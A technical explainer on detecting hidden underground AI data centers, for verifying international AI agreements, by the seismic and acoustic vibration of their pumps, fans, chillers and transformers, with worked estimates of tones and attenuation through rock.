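# Seismic and acoustic signatures of cooling and electrical machinery in buried facilities

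## What a buried data center must run, and how its vibration could be measured

A data center houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Some operators have put theirs underground, in old mines and military bunkers. The pumps, fans, compressors and transformers run day and night, and they all vibrate at steady frequencies. Some of this vibration passes through the floor into the rock and travels as seismic waves, and some leaves through shafts and vents as sound. Seismologists mostly regard such vibration as a nuisance. *Seismic Signals and Noise* (Bormann and Wielandt, 2013), a chapter of a manual for seismic observatories, lists sawmills and pumps as sources of noise at nearly a single frequency.

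The hum has become interesting because several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI by restricting the specialized chips used to train it. The literature counts these chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia processor. A government that wanted to cheat could install undeclared chips inside a mountain. Could another country find such a site by its vibration, or at least confirm a suspicion about a particular mountain? Confirming is much easier because it involves checking only one hillside instead of searching a whole country.

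### Vibration in the proposals for verifying AI agreements

Seismometers already serve arms control as the standard instrument for detecting underground nuclear tests, as described in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). But according to *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks essay on lessons for AI, seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell a test from an earthquake, and the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests. A cooling plant produces a far weaker signal than a nuclear test, but the signal is continuous.

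Most writers on AI agreements would look for hidden data centers by other means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and location tracking built into chips. None is seismic or acoustic. The paper also lists ways to evade remote sensing, including building the data center underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspections, visible and infrared images from above, records from equipment suppliers, and open sources such as social media posts. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) assumes that intelligence services can probably locate sites as small as about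 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals and found geophysical methods in only one, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Scher and Thiergart suggest using geophysical MASINT (measurement and signature intelligence, the American term for identifying things by their physical traces) to detect secret underground sites. They intend it to detect the digging rather than the running machines, and they warn that it may not distinguish a data center from any other excavation.

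Koopmanschap and Barten go further and name the vibration of cooling compressors and fans as a signature. They call it "a confirmation tool, not a search tool", because the sensors must be near the suspected site, and they add that vibration damping could defeat it. For the point about confirmation, they cite ODNI's *MASINT Primer* (2022), a brochure from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The brochure contains no such statement; it only lists vibrations and pressure waves among the traces that may reveal underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten's reason is still sensible, but they don't specify how near the sensors must be.

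The closest estimate of detection range in this literature is for an underwater data center. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimated how far away a hydrophone could detect the transformer hum of a large data center on the seabed. They calculated a range of 3 to 60 km and considered 5 to 20 km more defensible. Sound travels far better in water than vibration does in most ground, so these distances do not apply to a data center inside a mountain. They also judged underground sites a more likely way to cheat than underwater ones, because technicians can enter them to make repairs.

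JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, rated vibration sensing as promising in its report *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999). The report gave sensors in the ground a range of 1 km or less, so an inspector would have to place them close to the site.

Vibration is still worth examining because a buried site can evade the better detection methods. Satellite analysts recognize data centers largely by their outdoor cooling equipment, and a site inside a mountain that is cooled by water piped from a fjord may have none. Electricity records are another strong lead. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, showed that even 16 chips, drawing about 26 kW with their cooling, are detectable if they have their own meter. But that analysis excludes off-grid power. Scher and Thiergart point out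 that some naval reactors produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to run 100,000 H100s, which need about 130 MW. An operator with a private power plant would not appear in grid records but would have more rotating machinery.

### Why the heat must leave the rock

Almost every watt that a server draws turns into heat. Take a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about 10 MW. The surrounding rock cannot soak that up. If the walls of a cavern stay warmer than the rock behind them by ΔT, the heat flowing into each square meter after a time t is roughly

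q = k ΔT / √(π κ t),

where k is the rock's thermal conductivity (about 3 watts per meter per degree for granite) and κ its thermal diffusivity (about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s). With walls 20 °C too warm, the flow after one year is down to about 5 watts per square meter. Ten megawatts would need two million square meters of wall.

Water is the best way to carry heat out of a buried data center. To remove 10 MW while warming by 10 °C, air would have to flow at about 830 cubic meters a second, whereas water needs only 0.24 cubic meters a second, which fits in a pipe. Pumping that water around a circuit against a pressure of, say, 3 bar takes roughly 100 kW. This gives a first estimate of the scale of the vibration source, excluding fans and compressors.

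In an air-cooled server, small fans blow heat from the chips into the room, and larger fans push the room's air over coils full of cold water. In a liquid-cooled server, water runs through a metal plate clamped to each chip. Either way, pumped water then carries the heat to a chiller or a heat exchanger. A chiller is a large refrigerator whose compressor moves heat from cold water to something warmer. In a heat exchanger, which has no moving parts, heat passes through a metal wall from warm water to colder water. The heat then goes into the open air through a cooling tower or a radiator with fans, or into a river, a lake or the sea.

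| Machine | What it does | When a site can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Step the supply voltage down for servers and motors | Hardly ever |
| Coolant pumps | Drive water between servers, coils and heat exchangers | Only in small sites with pure air cooling |
| Server and room fans | Cool the parts that no liquid reaches | When liquid cools everything |
| Chillers | Move heat from cold water to warmer surroundings | When the surroundings are colder than the coolant |
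| Cooling-tower or radiator fans | Pass the heat to outdoor air | When the heat goes into a river, lake or sea |
| Intake pumps | Bring in river, lake or sea water | When the heat goes into the air |
| Generators | Make power on site | When the grid supplies it, outages and tests aside |

A data center's cooling equipment depends on its size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents normally has cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. A site with 1,000 has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so some of this equipment is out of sight even at above-ground sites.

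### Underground sites, and the decline of the chiller

The best-documented underground example is the Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former olivine mine on the Norwegian coast. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* lists the power of the mine's Level 3 as 80 MW and describes how pumps bring in fjord water at 8 °C. According to the news site BeBeez, twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each serve that level, for a total of 90 MW, and a separate freshwater circuit cools the servers. If the fjord water warms by 10 °C, removing 80 MW of heat takes about 2 cubic meters of water per second. HPE (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had delivered the liquid-cooled Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer, to the same mine.

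Other sites are older, and their operators disclose less about the machinery. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes Pionen, a 1943 civil defense bunker about 30 meters below Stockholm, where the backup generators are diesel engines from German submarines. It also describes the Iron Mountain data center in a limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the air stays at 12 to 13 °C all year. Burying computers is therefore ordinary engineering, and the Lefdal site is large enough to matter for AI agreements.

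Lefdal is also an example of the move toward cooling without chillers. A chiller is necessary only when the coolant has to be colder than the air or water that receives the heat. Room air has to stay cool, so air-cooled servers need cold water and, in most climates, a compressor for at least part of the year. Water piped to cold plates on the chips can be much warmer, around 40 °C, and outdoor air is rarely that hot. A liquid-cooled facility may therefore need only a radiator and some fans, and one next to a cold fjord can do without the fans.

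Newer AI hardware is pushing operators toward liquid cooling. BeBeez reports that Lefdal uses it to cool 300 kW in a single rack, far more than air can handle. Parshall observes that the most efficient chip designs require it. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's planned Stargate site at Narvik in northern Norway will use closed-loop, direct-to-chip cooling.

The effect on machinery is large. Engineers express a data center's overhead as its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives Lefdal a PUE of 1.15, which leaves 1.5 MW for everything other than computing at a site with 10 MW of servers. For small hidden sites with ordinary air conditioning, Parshall estimates that cooling adds 30 to 110% to the servers' load and uses 60% as a working value, which would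 be 6 MW for the same servers. An underwater data center can need even less power for cooling than Lefdal. Teague and colleagues report that Microsoft's experimental capsule used 3% of its power for cooling.

This weakens the usual account of the signal, because Koopmanschap and Barten name compressors and fans, which a careful operator beside cold water can leave out. The site would still need pumps and transformers, so detection would have to rely on those machines alone.

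### Units

Frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A pump shaft that turns 1,800 times a minute turns 30 times a second, so a slight imbalance in it shakes the floor at 30 Hz.

Ground velocity is how fast the ground moves as it shakes, given here in nanometers per second (nm/s). For a steady vibration, the peak velocity equals 2π times the frequency times the peak displacement. Ground that shakes at 30 Hz with a peak velocity of 10 nm/s moves about 0.05 nanometers to either side, half the width of a hydrogen atom. Good instruments can detect motion this small.

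Random noise is spread over many frequencies, so its measured strength depends on the width of the frequency band. Power spectral density removes that dependence by giving the mean squared velocity per hertz of bandwidth. Noise with a density of 10 (nm/s)² per hertz has a typical velocity of √10, or 3.2 nm/s, in a band 1 Hz wide, but only 0.32 nm/s in a band 0.01 Hz wide. Attempts to detect a distant pump use narrow bands because a perfectly steady tone keeps its full strength in them while the noise weakens.

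A level in decibels (dB) is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of an amplitude ratio, so 20 dB is a factor of 10 in amplitude and 60 dB is a factor of 1,000. According to Bormann and Wielandt, natural ground noise can vary by 60 dB with place, season and weather. Errors that look small in decibels can matter a great deal. Teague and colleagues give their underwater source level an uncertainty of ±15 dB, which is a factor of 10 in range under the rule they use for loss with distance.

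A decibel figure is also ambiguous without its reference value. Happer and colleagues put the noise of a geophone at about −50 dB relative to 1 (µm/s)² per hertz. Bormann and Wielandt use 1 (m/s)² per hertz as the reference, which would make the same noise about −170 dB.

### Sensors

The geophone is the standard sensor in seismic surveying. It contains a magnet and a coil, one of them mounted on a spring. When the ground shakes, they move relative to each other and the coil produces a voltage proportional to velocity. Geophones are inexpensive and rugged, and they cover the band from about 10 to 250 Hz that Happer and colleagues consider most useful for machinery. The geophone noise they quote, −50 dB, equals the 10 (nm/s)² per hertz in the example above. They put the natural noise of the ground between −40 and −80 dB, so at a quiet site the geophone's own noise can exceed the ground's and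 limit what is detectable.

A broadband seismometer uses electronic feedback to hold its mass nearly still and measures the force this takes. It is much more sensitive at low frequencies and costs far more. Many permanent stations have one, but a station that stores 100 samples a second cannot record frequencies above 50 Hz, including a transformer's main hum at 100 or 120 Hz.

Infrasound sensors are very sensitive barometers that detect sound in air below about 20 Hz, the range in which large, slow fans produce sound. Distributed acoustic sensing (DAS) uses an optical fiber as a line of vibration sensors. An instrument at one end sends laser pulses down the fiber, and tiny changes in the light that scatters back show where the fiber is stretching. One instrument can cover tens of kilometers of cable.

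An array is a group of sensors that record on a common clock. To locate a source, Happer and colleagues want at least three sensors, and preferably many more, placed around the source. They also considered measuring the ground's motion from afar with a laser. The laser's noise was 30 dB above a geophone's even in the calmest air, and 50 to 60 dB above in daytime turbulence, so they thought it impractical beyond a fraction of a kilometer. Someone therefore has to place instruments near the site, either under a treaty right or secretly.

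### Five premises

To find or confirm a buried data center by its vibration, all of the following have to be true.

1. The machines make stable tones, at frequencies that stay nearly constant for hours or days, and not just a broad rumble.
2. Enough of each tone survives the journey through the rock to a place where a sensor can stand.
3. An analyst can recover the tone from the background noise with a recording of practical length.
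4. The analyst can recognize what made it. Happer and colleagues thought the spectrum of an exhaust fan "of little value in itself", and a mine or a waterworks runs the same kinds of pumps as a data center.
5. The operator cannot suppress the vibration completely, whether with springs and rubber under the machines or by choosing quieter ones.

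## The tones that pumps, chillers, fans and transformers make

Maintenance engineers diagnose machines by fixing a sensor to a bearing housing, recording a vibration spectrum, and inferring from the positions of the peaks whether a shaft is bent or a bearing has begun to crack. This practice, called condition monitoring, works because each mechanical cause produces vibration at a predictable frequency, which usually depends on the motor's speed.

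### Motor speed

Most large pumps and fans run on induction motors. Coils in the fixed part of the motor produce a rotating magnetic field, and each cycle of the grid's current moves the field past two magnetic poles. The field's speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) is therefore

n = 120 × f / p,

where f is the grid frequency and p the number of poles. The rotor turns a little slower than the field, because only a field that moves past the rotor can induce a current in it. This lag, the slip, is typically 1 or 2% in a large motor at full load and close to zero at idle.

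| Poles | Speed without slip, 50 Hz grid | Tone at 1.5% slip | Speed without slip, 60 Hz grid | Tone at 1.5% slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 rpm | 49.3 Hz | 3,600 rpm | 59.1 Hz |
| 4 | 1,500 rpm | 24.6 Hz | 1,800 rpm | 29.6 Hz |
| 6 | 1,000 rpm | 16.4 Hz | 1,200 rpm | 19.7 Hz |
| 8 | 750 rpm | 12.3 Hz | 900 rpm | 14.8 Hz |

Because slip depends on load, two identical pumps side by side rarely turn at exactly the same rate, and each one's tone shifts slightly when its load changes. At a site that makes its own electricity, f is the frequency its generators produce.

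### The force from an unbalanced rotor

No rotor is perfectly symmetrical. According to ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2016), the current international standard for balancing rigid rotors, every rotor has its own distribution of unbalance, even in series production. If the center of mass lies a distance e from the shaft's axis, a rotor of mass m pulls on its bearings with a force

F = m e ω²,

where ω is 2π times the rotation rate. The direction of the force turns with the shaft, so the floor feels one push and one pull per revolution. The result is a tone at the rotation rate.

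Engineers use a grade, G = e ω, in millimeters per second, to specify how well a rotor must be balanced. The force is m G ω. ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2003), the previous edition of the standard, recommends G2.5 for compressors and for motors above 950 rpm, and a looser G6.3 for pumps and fans. Balancing Services' guide to the current standard, *ISO 21940 Balance Quality G Grades*, still lists grades from G0.4 to G4000.

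A 500 kg rotor that turns 30 times a second has an ω of 188 radians per second. If it just meets G2.5, its center of mass may sit 13 micrometers off the axis. The resulting force is 500 × 0.0025 × 188, or about 240 newtons (N), roughly 5% of the rotor's weight. This force is the source for the running example in the sections that follow.

| Grade | Offset at 30 Hz | Force from a 500 kg rotor | Typical use of the grade |
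|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 5 µm | 94 N | Grinding-machine drives |
| G2.5 | 13 µm | 240 N | Compressors, faster motors |
| G6.3 | 33 µm | 590 N | Pumps, fans |
| G16 | 85 µm | 1,500 N | Crushing machines, farm machinery |

The example is a fairly big machine. ISO gives 30% as the rotor's typical share of a motor's total mass, so this motor would weigh about 1.7 tonnes and deliver something like 300 kW, which would suit a chiller. The pumps of the 10 MW site in the previous section need about 100 kW in all, so their rotors would be lighter.

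The grades are tolerances for a rotor as it leaves the workshop. Years of service can erode an impeller or leave deposits on one side of a fan, and a worn machine may drift to G16 or beyond, where the same rotor exerts 1,500 N. To reduce the force, an operator can have the rotor balanced more finely, to G1 or below. ISO warns that achieving very small offsets also requires very round shaft journals, and sometimes balancing the rotor in the machine's own bearings.

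The formula also assumes that the bearing housing hardly moves, which is reasonable for a machine bolted to rock. Springs or rubber under the machine reduce the force that reaches the floor, as discussed in the section on vibration isolation.

A private power plant could be a stronger source than any pump. In an ISO worked example, a 3,600 kg turbine rotor spinning at 3,000 rpm may load its two bearings with forces of 1,200 N and 2,000 N at 50 Hz.

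### A hundred machines

The forces from the many similar pumps and fans at a large site partly cancel, because at any moment some rotors pull up while others pull down. When N equal forces at the same frequency have random phases, their typical total is √N times a single force. A hundred copies of the example machine therefore produce about 2,400 N, a tenth of the 24,000 N they would produce if they ran in step. By the same rule, one worn machine at G16 contributes as much as forty good ones.

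Slip further weakens the total within a narrow frequency band. If the hundred motors differ in speed by up to 0.5%, their tones spread over 0.15 Hz. A band 0.01 Hz wide would then contain the tones of about seven machines, with a typical combined force of some 600 N. Adding machines widens the cluster of lines, but the strongest line grows slowly, so a single poorly maintained pump could well be the most detectable source on the site.

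### Other lines in the spectrum

If the shafts of a motor and its pump are misaligned, the coupling between them flexes as it turns and pushes the bearings sideways twice per revolution. This produces a tone at twice the rotation rate, which is 60 Hz for a machine turning at 30 Hz. Severe misalignment adds further harmonics.

Fans and pumps also make a tone at the blade-pass frequency, which is the rotation rate times the number of blades, because each blade produces a small pulse of pressure as it passes a fixed edge in the housing. ASHRAE's *Noise and Vibration Control*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, notes that all fans make this tone and its harmonics, though it may be barely noticeable. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Noise and Vibration Control* (2022), a design manual for military buildings, gives the example of a pump with a ten-blade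 impeller running at 1,800 rpm, which makes tones at its rotation rate of 30 Hz and its blade-pass frequency of 300 Hz.

A damaged ball bearing clicks whenever a ball rolls over the flaw. For a bearing with N balls of diameter d, whose centers run on a circle of diameter D, the click rate for a flaw in the outer ring is approximately

(N/2) × (1 − d/D) × rotation rate.

For a flaw in the inner ring, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus. With nine balls, d/D of 0.2 and a 30 Hz shaft, an outer-ring flaw makes a tone at 108 Hz and an inner-ring flaw makes one at 162 Hz. Engineers can tell these tones from shaft harmonics because neither is a whole-number multiple of 30 Hz. A healthy bearing makes almost no such tones.

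Gears produce a tone at the rotation rate times the number of teeth, so a 25-tooth gear on a 30 Hz shaft produces a tone at 750 Hz. An eccentric gear presses harder on one side, which makes the tone swell and fade once per turn. Such variation produces sidebands, which are weaker lines on either side of the tone, separated from it by the rate of variation. In this example they are at 720 and 780 Hz. A broken rotor conductor in an induction motor produces much closer sidebands, separated from the rotation tone by the slip in hertz times the number of poles. For the four-pole motor on a 60 Hz grid in the first table, that separation is 1.8 Hz.

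Turbulence, by contrast, produces broadband noise, because eddies in air or water strike walls and blades at random. ASHRAE associates forward-curved fans with a rumble between roughly 11 and 90 Hz, in the same range as the rotation tones of most motors. The rumble can be loud in a fan room but is of little use to a distant listener, because no narrow band holds much of its energy.

### Fans and pumps

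Mechanical stress and noise limit how fast a fan's blade tips can move, usually to about 50 or 60 m/s, so larger fans turn more slowly. A cooling-tower fan 8 m across might turn twice a second. With eight blades, its blade-pass tone is at 16 Hz, in the infrasound range. A six-bladed 2 m fan turning at 600 rpm has its tone at 60 Hz. When the number of blades is unknown, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers assumes a tone between about 44 and 88 Hz for propeller-type cooling towers and between 180 and 350 Hz for towers with centrifugal fans. A later section discusses measured spectra of large fans at a reactor in Oak Ridge.

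A slow fan exerts little unbalance force, since the force at a given balance grade is proportional to speed. A 500 kg fan at 2 Hz and grade G6.3 produces 40 N. The motor that drives it through a gearbox adds its own tone at 25 or 30 Hz.

To account for a fan's blade-pass tone, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers adds 2 to 8 dB to the estimated noise of the octave band that contains it (a band whose upper limit is twice its lower limit). The figure for a propeller fan is 5 dB, which means the tone has about twice the power of all the turbulence noise in the band. The octave band around 63 Hz is 44 Hz wide, so close to the fan, a propeller fan's tone in that band would stand some 20 dB above the noise in a band 1 Hz wide.

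A fan's noise level depends heavily on how the fan is run. The same manual adds as much as 15 dB to the noise of a fan running far from its best efficiency, and ASHRAE warns that an obstructed inlet strengthens the blade-pass tone of a propeller fan. A catalog can therefore predict the frequency of a fan's tone much better than its strength.

The small fans inside servers are numerous, but their combined force is small. Suppose that 10,000 H100-equivalents sit in 1,250 air-cooled servers with ten fans each, and that each fan has a 100-gram rotor that turns at 9,000 rpm and is balanced to grade G6.3. One fan then exerts about 0.6 N at 150 Hz. With random phases, all 12,500 would together exert about 66 N. In practice the fans run at different speeds, which spreads this force over many frequencies.

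Most large pumps have four-pole motors, or two-pole motors for higher pressure. An impeller with five to seven vanes on a 30 Hz shaft produces a blade-pass tone between 150 and 210 Hz. In high-pressure pumps, the vanes pass closer to the edge of the housing. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, this can raise the blade-pass peaks by 5 dB, and sometimes 10 dB, usually in the bands around 1,000 and 2,000 Hz.

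These handbooks were written to protect people in buildings from noise, and they mostly give the sound level in air about a meter from the machine. That level is not enough to determine the force the machine exerts on the floor. The balance grades give this force, but only for the tone at the rotation rate. No comparably simple rule gives the force at the blade-pass frequency, so the running example uses the rotation tone.

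### Chillers and diesels

In a screw chiller, two meshing rotors compress the refrigerant, and each lobe of the driving rotor delivers one pulse of gas. A U.S. Army Corps of Engineers manual describes units with 350 to 1,055 kW of cooling capacity that run at or near 3,600 rpm. With five lobes on the driving rotor, a common design, they produce a tone just below 300 Hz. An older version of the manual, *TM 5-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090*, lists sound levels that fit this, with 70 dB in the 31 Hz octave band, 80 dB in the 125 Hz band, and 92 dB in the 250 Hz band, which contains the tone. The tone can bother even people who are used to machinery. *Addressing noise problems in screw chillers* (1999) reports on two hospitals where three such chillers caused complaints of "pure tone" noise.

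Removing 10 MW of heat would take about ten of the largest units of this type. A single centrifugal chiller, which compresses the refrigerant with a fast impeller, could do it, since the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers lists models up to 14 MW. In many centrifugal chillers, a gearbox spins the impeller much faster than the motor, so the spectrum contains two rotation rates and a gear tone.

Newer centrifugal chillers often have magnetic bearings, which hold the shaft without contact. In these chillers, a variable-speed motor drives the impeller directly, without a gearbox. Construction Specifier's *Controlling mechanical system noise* rates them as significantly less noisy than other types. Their small rotors may turn at 15,000 to 40,000 rpm, so even their rotation tone is at 250 to 670 Hz, at or above the top of the band that Happer and colleagues found most useful for machinery. A 10 kg rotor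 balanced to grade G2.5 and turning at 400 Hz exerts an imbalance force of about 63 N. An operator who needs chillers but wants to avoid low tones would choose this type.

Standby diesels run far more roughly. A four-stroke cylinder fires once every two turns, so the firing rate is half the number of cylinders times the rotation rate, or 150 Hz for a twelve-cylinder engine at 1,500 rpm. Small differences between cylinders add spectral lines at every multiple of half the rotation rate, here every 12.5 Hz. ISO puts complete truck and locomotive engines at balance grade G100, a limit forty times looser than a compressor's, and notes that some crankshaft designs cannot be balanced even in theory. But a standby diesel runs only during outages and tests, so a listener would need to be recording then, unless the site depends on diesels for all its power.

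### Transformers

A transformer has no moving parts, yet it vibrates all the time. Its core is a stack of thin steel sheets, and steel changes length slightly when magnetized, an effect known as magnetostriction. The direction of the magnetic field makes no difference. As Transformer Magazine's *Transformer noise* explains, the core therefore stretches and contracts twice in each cycle of the current. In symbols, the change in length depends roughly on the square of the field, and

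cos²(2πft) = ½ + ½ cos(2π × 2f × t),

which oscillates at 2f. The hum is at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid and at 120 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. Since the stretching does not follow the square exactly, harmonics appear as well. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers list 120, 240, 360, 480 and 600 Hz for American transformers.

The windings vibrate too. A magnetic field pushes sideways on a wire that carries current, and Siemens' *Why are power transformers so noisy* describes how this force deforms the windings at twice the grid frequency. Load current produces much of the field around the windings, so the force grows with the square of the current, according to TestGuy's *Transformer Humming Noise Explained*.

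The vibration of a transformer's core depends on the voltage, which the grid holds nearly constant, so the core hums almost as much when the transformer is idle as when it is busy. Only the vibration from the windings changes with the load. The two vibrations share a frequency and can partly cancel or reinforce each other, so an analyst could not infer the load directly from the strength of the hum.

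Both vibrations travel from the core and windings through the insulating oil to the steel tank walls, which radiate the sound, according to the trade magazine Transformer Technology. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reports that a transformer can become about 10 dB louder if its sheets or bolts work loose, and that buyers can order one that is 15 to 20 dB quieter than normal.

A transformer's hum has no slip and stays at exactly twice the grid frequency. Large grids usually keep within about 0.05 Hz of their nominal frequency, so the hum drifts by up to 0.1 Hz. An analyst can follow that drift by recording the voltage at any wall socket on the same grid. Every other transformer on the grid hums at the same frequency and drifts with it, which makes it hard to tell which one a recorded hum comes from. Induction motors make this harder, because the magnetic pull between their fixed and rotating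 parts also varies at twice the grid frequency.

### Variable-speed drives

Modern cooling plants often have a variable-speed drive between the grid and the motor. The drive converts the grid's current to direct current, then switches it rapidly to make alternating current at any chosen frequency. The f in the speed formula is then the drive's output frequency, so the tone may fall anywhere in the motor's range. Operators like drives because the power a fan needs falls with roughly the cube of its speed, so running 20% slower saves almost half the electricity.

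Machines are also weaker sources when they run slower. For a rotor with a fixed offset, the unbalance force is proportional to the square of the speed. If the example machine slows from 30 Hz to 18 Hz, its force drops from 240 N to about 85 N. ASHRAE gives the reduction in fan noise as 50 times the base-10 logarithm of the speed ratio, or 15 dB at half speed. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers expects a cooling tower to be only 8 to 10 dB quieter at half speed.

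For detection, the blurring of the tone matters more. A controller that measures water temperature or pressure may adjust the speed every few seconds. If the example machine's speed varies evenly over a 1% range, its tone spreads over 0.3 Hz, or thirty bands of 0.01 Hz. Each band then holds a thirtieth of the power, as if the force were a little over 40 N. The blade-pass tone of a six-vane pump spreads over six times as many hertz. Since all these tones shift in proportion to the speed, software that tracks the speed can recover part of the loss if at least one tone is strong enough to follow.

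Variable-speed drives can also keep similar machines from sharing a frequency. ASHRAE recommends controllers that skip speeds that would make the building resonate or at which another fan in the same system already runs. The drive's electronic switching also makes the motor whine, generally at several thousand hertz, which is too high to travel far in rock.

A pump on a drive could hold its tone more closely than one connected directly to the mains if its setting and load stay constant. Servers in a long training run can give off nearly constant heat, and an operator may leave the coolant pumps at a fixed setting. The drive's output frequency then comes from a quartz clock, which is steadier than the grid, and the constant load keeps the motor's slip constant.

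## How a tone weakens on its way through rock

Rock weakens a tone but does not change its frequency. *Seismology I*, a set of lecture slides on the waves that a force produces, states that, far from the source, the ground's displacement is proportional to the force applied one travel time earlier. A rotor that pushes on a cavern floor 30 times a second therefore makes a distant hillside vibrate 30 times a second, though much more weakly. The wave weakens because it spreads over a growing area and the rock turns some of its energy into heat.

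### Spreading

A vibrating machine sends out two types of body wave, which travel through the interior of the ground in all directions. Compressional waves move the rock back and forth along the direction of travel, while shear waves are slower and move it sideways. *Induced earthquake source parameters, attenuation, and site effects from waveform envelopes* (Eulenfeld, Hillers and colleagues, 2022) gives speeds near the surface of about 6 km/s for compressional waves and 3.5 km/s for shear waves in the hard bedrock of southern Finland.

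The energy of a body wave spreads over a sphere of area 4πr² at distance r from the source, so the power through each square meter falls as 1/r². The amplitude falls as 1/r, because power is proportional to amplitude squared. A surface wave spreads only along the ground, over a widening ring, so its amplitude falls as 1/√r. Between 1 km and 10 km from the source, the amplitude of a body wave falls by a factor of 10 and that of a surface wave by a factor of 3.2.

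Surface waves weaken less than body waves over long distances, and machines at ground level produce them readily. According to *Terrestrial Gravity Fluctuations* (2015), a review of ground motion near gravitational-wave detectors, Rayleigh waves, a type of surface wave, are excited most strongly by sources at or near the surface. A pump deep inside a mountain produces mostly body waves.

### Absorption

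Geophysicists describe absorption by the quality factor Q. In each cycle, a wave loses a fraction of about 2π/Q of its energy, or 6% if Q is 100. Over a distance r, absorption multiplies the amplitude by

exp(−π f r / (Q v)),

where f is the frequency and v the wave speed. This factor comes on top of the loss from spreading.

The loss per kilometer rises with frequency because shorter waves go through more cycles over the same distance. In rock with a shear-wave speed of 3,000 m/s, a 2 Hz wave is 1,500 m long, a 30 Hz wave 100 m and a 120 Hz wave 25 m, so one kilometer holds less than one cycle at 2 Hz and 40 cycles at 120 Hz. With a Q of 100, absorption over 1 km reduces the amplitude by 2% at 2 Hz, 27% at 30 Hz and 72% at 120 Hz. Over 10 km, the 2 Hz tone keeps 81% of its amplitude and the 30 Hz tone 4%, while the 120 Hz tone weakens by a factor of almost 300,000. Absorption alone would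 make a transformer's hum undetectable 10 km away in this rock.

Q and wave speed vary widely with the type of ground. Happer and colleagues assume a Q of 10 to 30 near the surface. *Urban Sensing Using Existing Fiber-Optic Networks* (2024) reports values of 6, 8 and 14 in three regions, based on the vibration of passing trucks at about 3 Hz. *Inelastic Dissipation in Wobbling Asteroids and Comets*, an astronomy paper, gives values for small samples of rock of about 250 for granite and 500 for basalt. The table below uses round numbers, with weathered rock simply as a case between soil and hard rock.

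| Ground | Shear-wave speed | Q | Loss per km at 2 Hz | At 30 Hz | At 120 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 300 m/s | 10 | 18 dB | 270 dB | 1,100 dB |
| Weathered rock | 1,500 m/s | 30 | 1.2 dB | 18 dB | 73 dB |
| Hard rock | 3,000 m/s | 100 | 0.2 dB | 2.7 dB | 11 dB |
| Very sound granite | 3,500 m/s | 1,000 | 0.02 dB | 0.2 dB | 0.9 dB |

Ten meters of this soil absorb as much of a tone as a kilometer of hard rock. A 30 Hz tone can cross a thin layer of soil just beneath a sensor, but it cannot travel a kilometer through soil alone.

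The estimate in the last row may even be too cautious for the best rock. Eulenfeld and colleagues analyzed small earthquakes that a geothermal project triggered about 6 km below the Helsinki area. Between 8 and 30 Hz, shear waves had to travel around 1,000 km before the rock absorbed 63% of their energy. At 20 Hz, that corresponds to a Q of about 40,000 for absorption alone. The Q for scattering was 1,000 to 10,000.

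In Finland, the absorption length also fell to about 30 km at both ends of the measured range, 3 Hz and 200 Hz, so a 20 Hz tone would weaken less with distance than a 3 Hz tone. This is an exception to the usual rule, described by Bormann and Wielandt, that the Earth acts as a low-pass filter and weakens high frequencies most. The formula with a constant Q is therefore only a first approximation. The Finnish waves also crossed several kilometers of deep rock, whereas a hidden site would probably lie within a few hundred meters of the surface, where cracks are more common. A Q of 100 is a reasonable middle value for such a site.

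### The ground velocity from one unbalanced motor

The standard solution for a steady force F inside a uniform solid gives the shear wave a displacement of

u = F / (4π ρ v² r),

where ρ is the density of the rock. The running example is the 240 N force from an unbalanced 500 kg rotor at 30 Hz. In rock with a density of 2,700 kg/m³ and a shear-wave speed of 3,000 m/s, the displacement 1 km away is 7.9 × 10⁻¹³ m. Multiplying by 2πf gives a velocity of 0.15 nm/s. Absorption with a Q of 100 reduces that to 0.11 nm/s. At the surface the motion doubles, because no rock above holds the ground back, and the result is about 0.2 nm/s. At 10 km the same steps give 0.001 nm/s.

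These figures are an original calculation, with no published measurement behind them. They rest on several assumptions:

- The motor stands directly on solid rock, without springs or rubber.
- The rock has the same speed, density and Q all the way to the sensor.
- The sensor is at least 100 m away. Closer in, the ground also moves in ways that die out faster than 1/r.
- The surface exactly doubles the motion. This holds for shear waves that come from straight below or that shake the ground horizontally, and is approximate for others.
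- Only the direct shear wave counts. The compressional wave has at most about a third of its amplitude.
- The velocities are peak values, because 240 N is the peak force.

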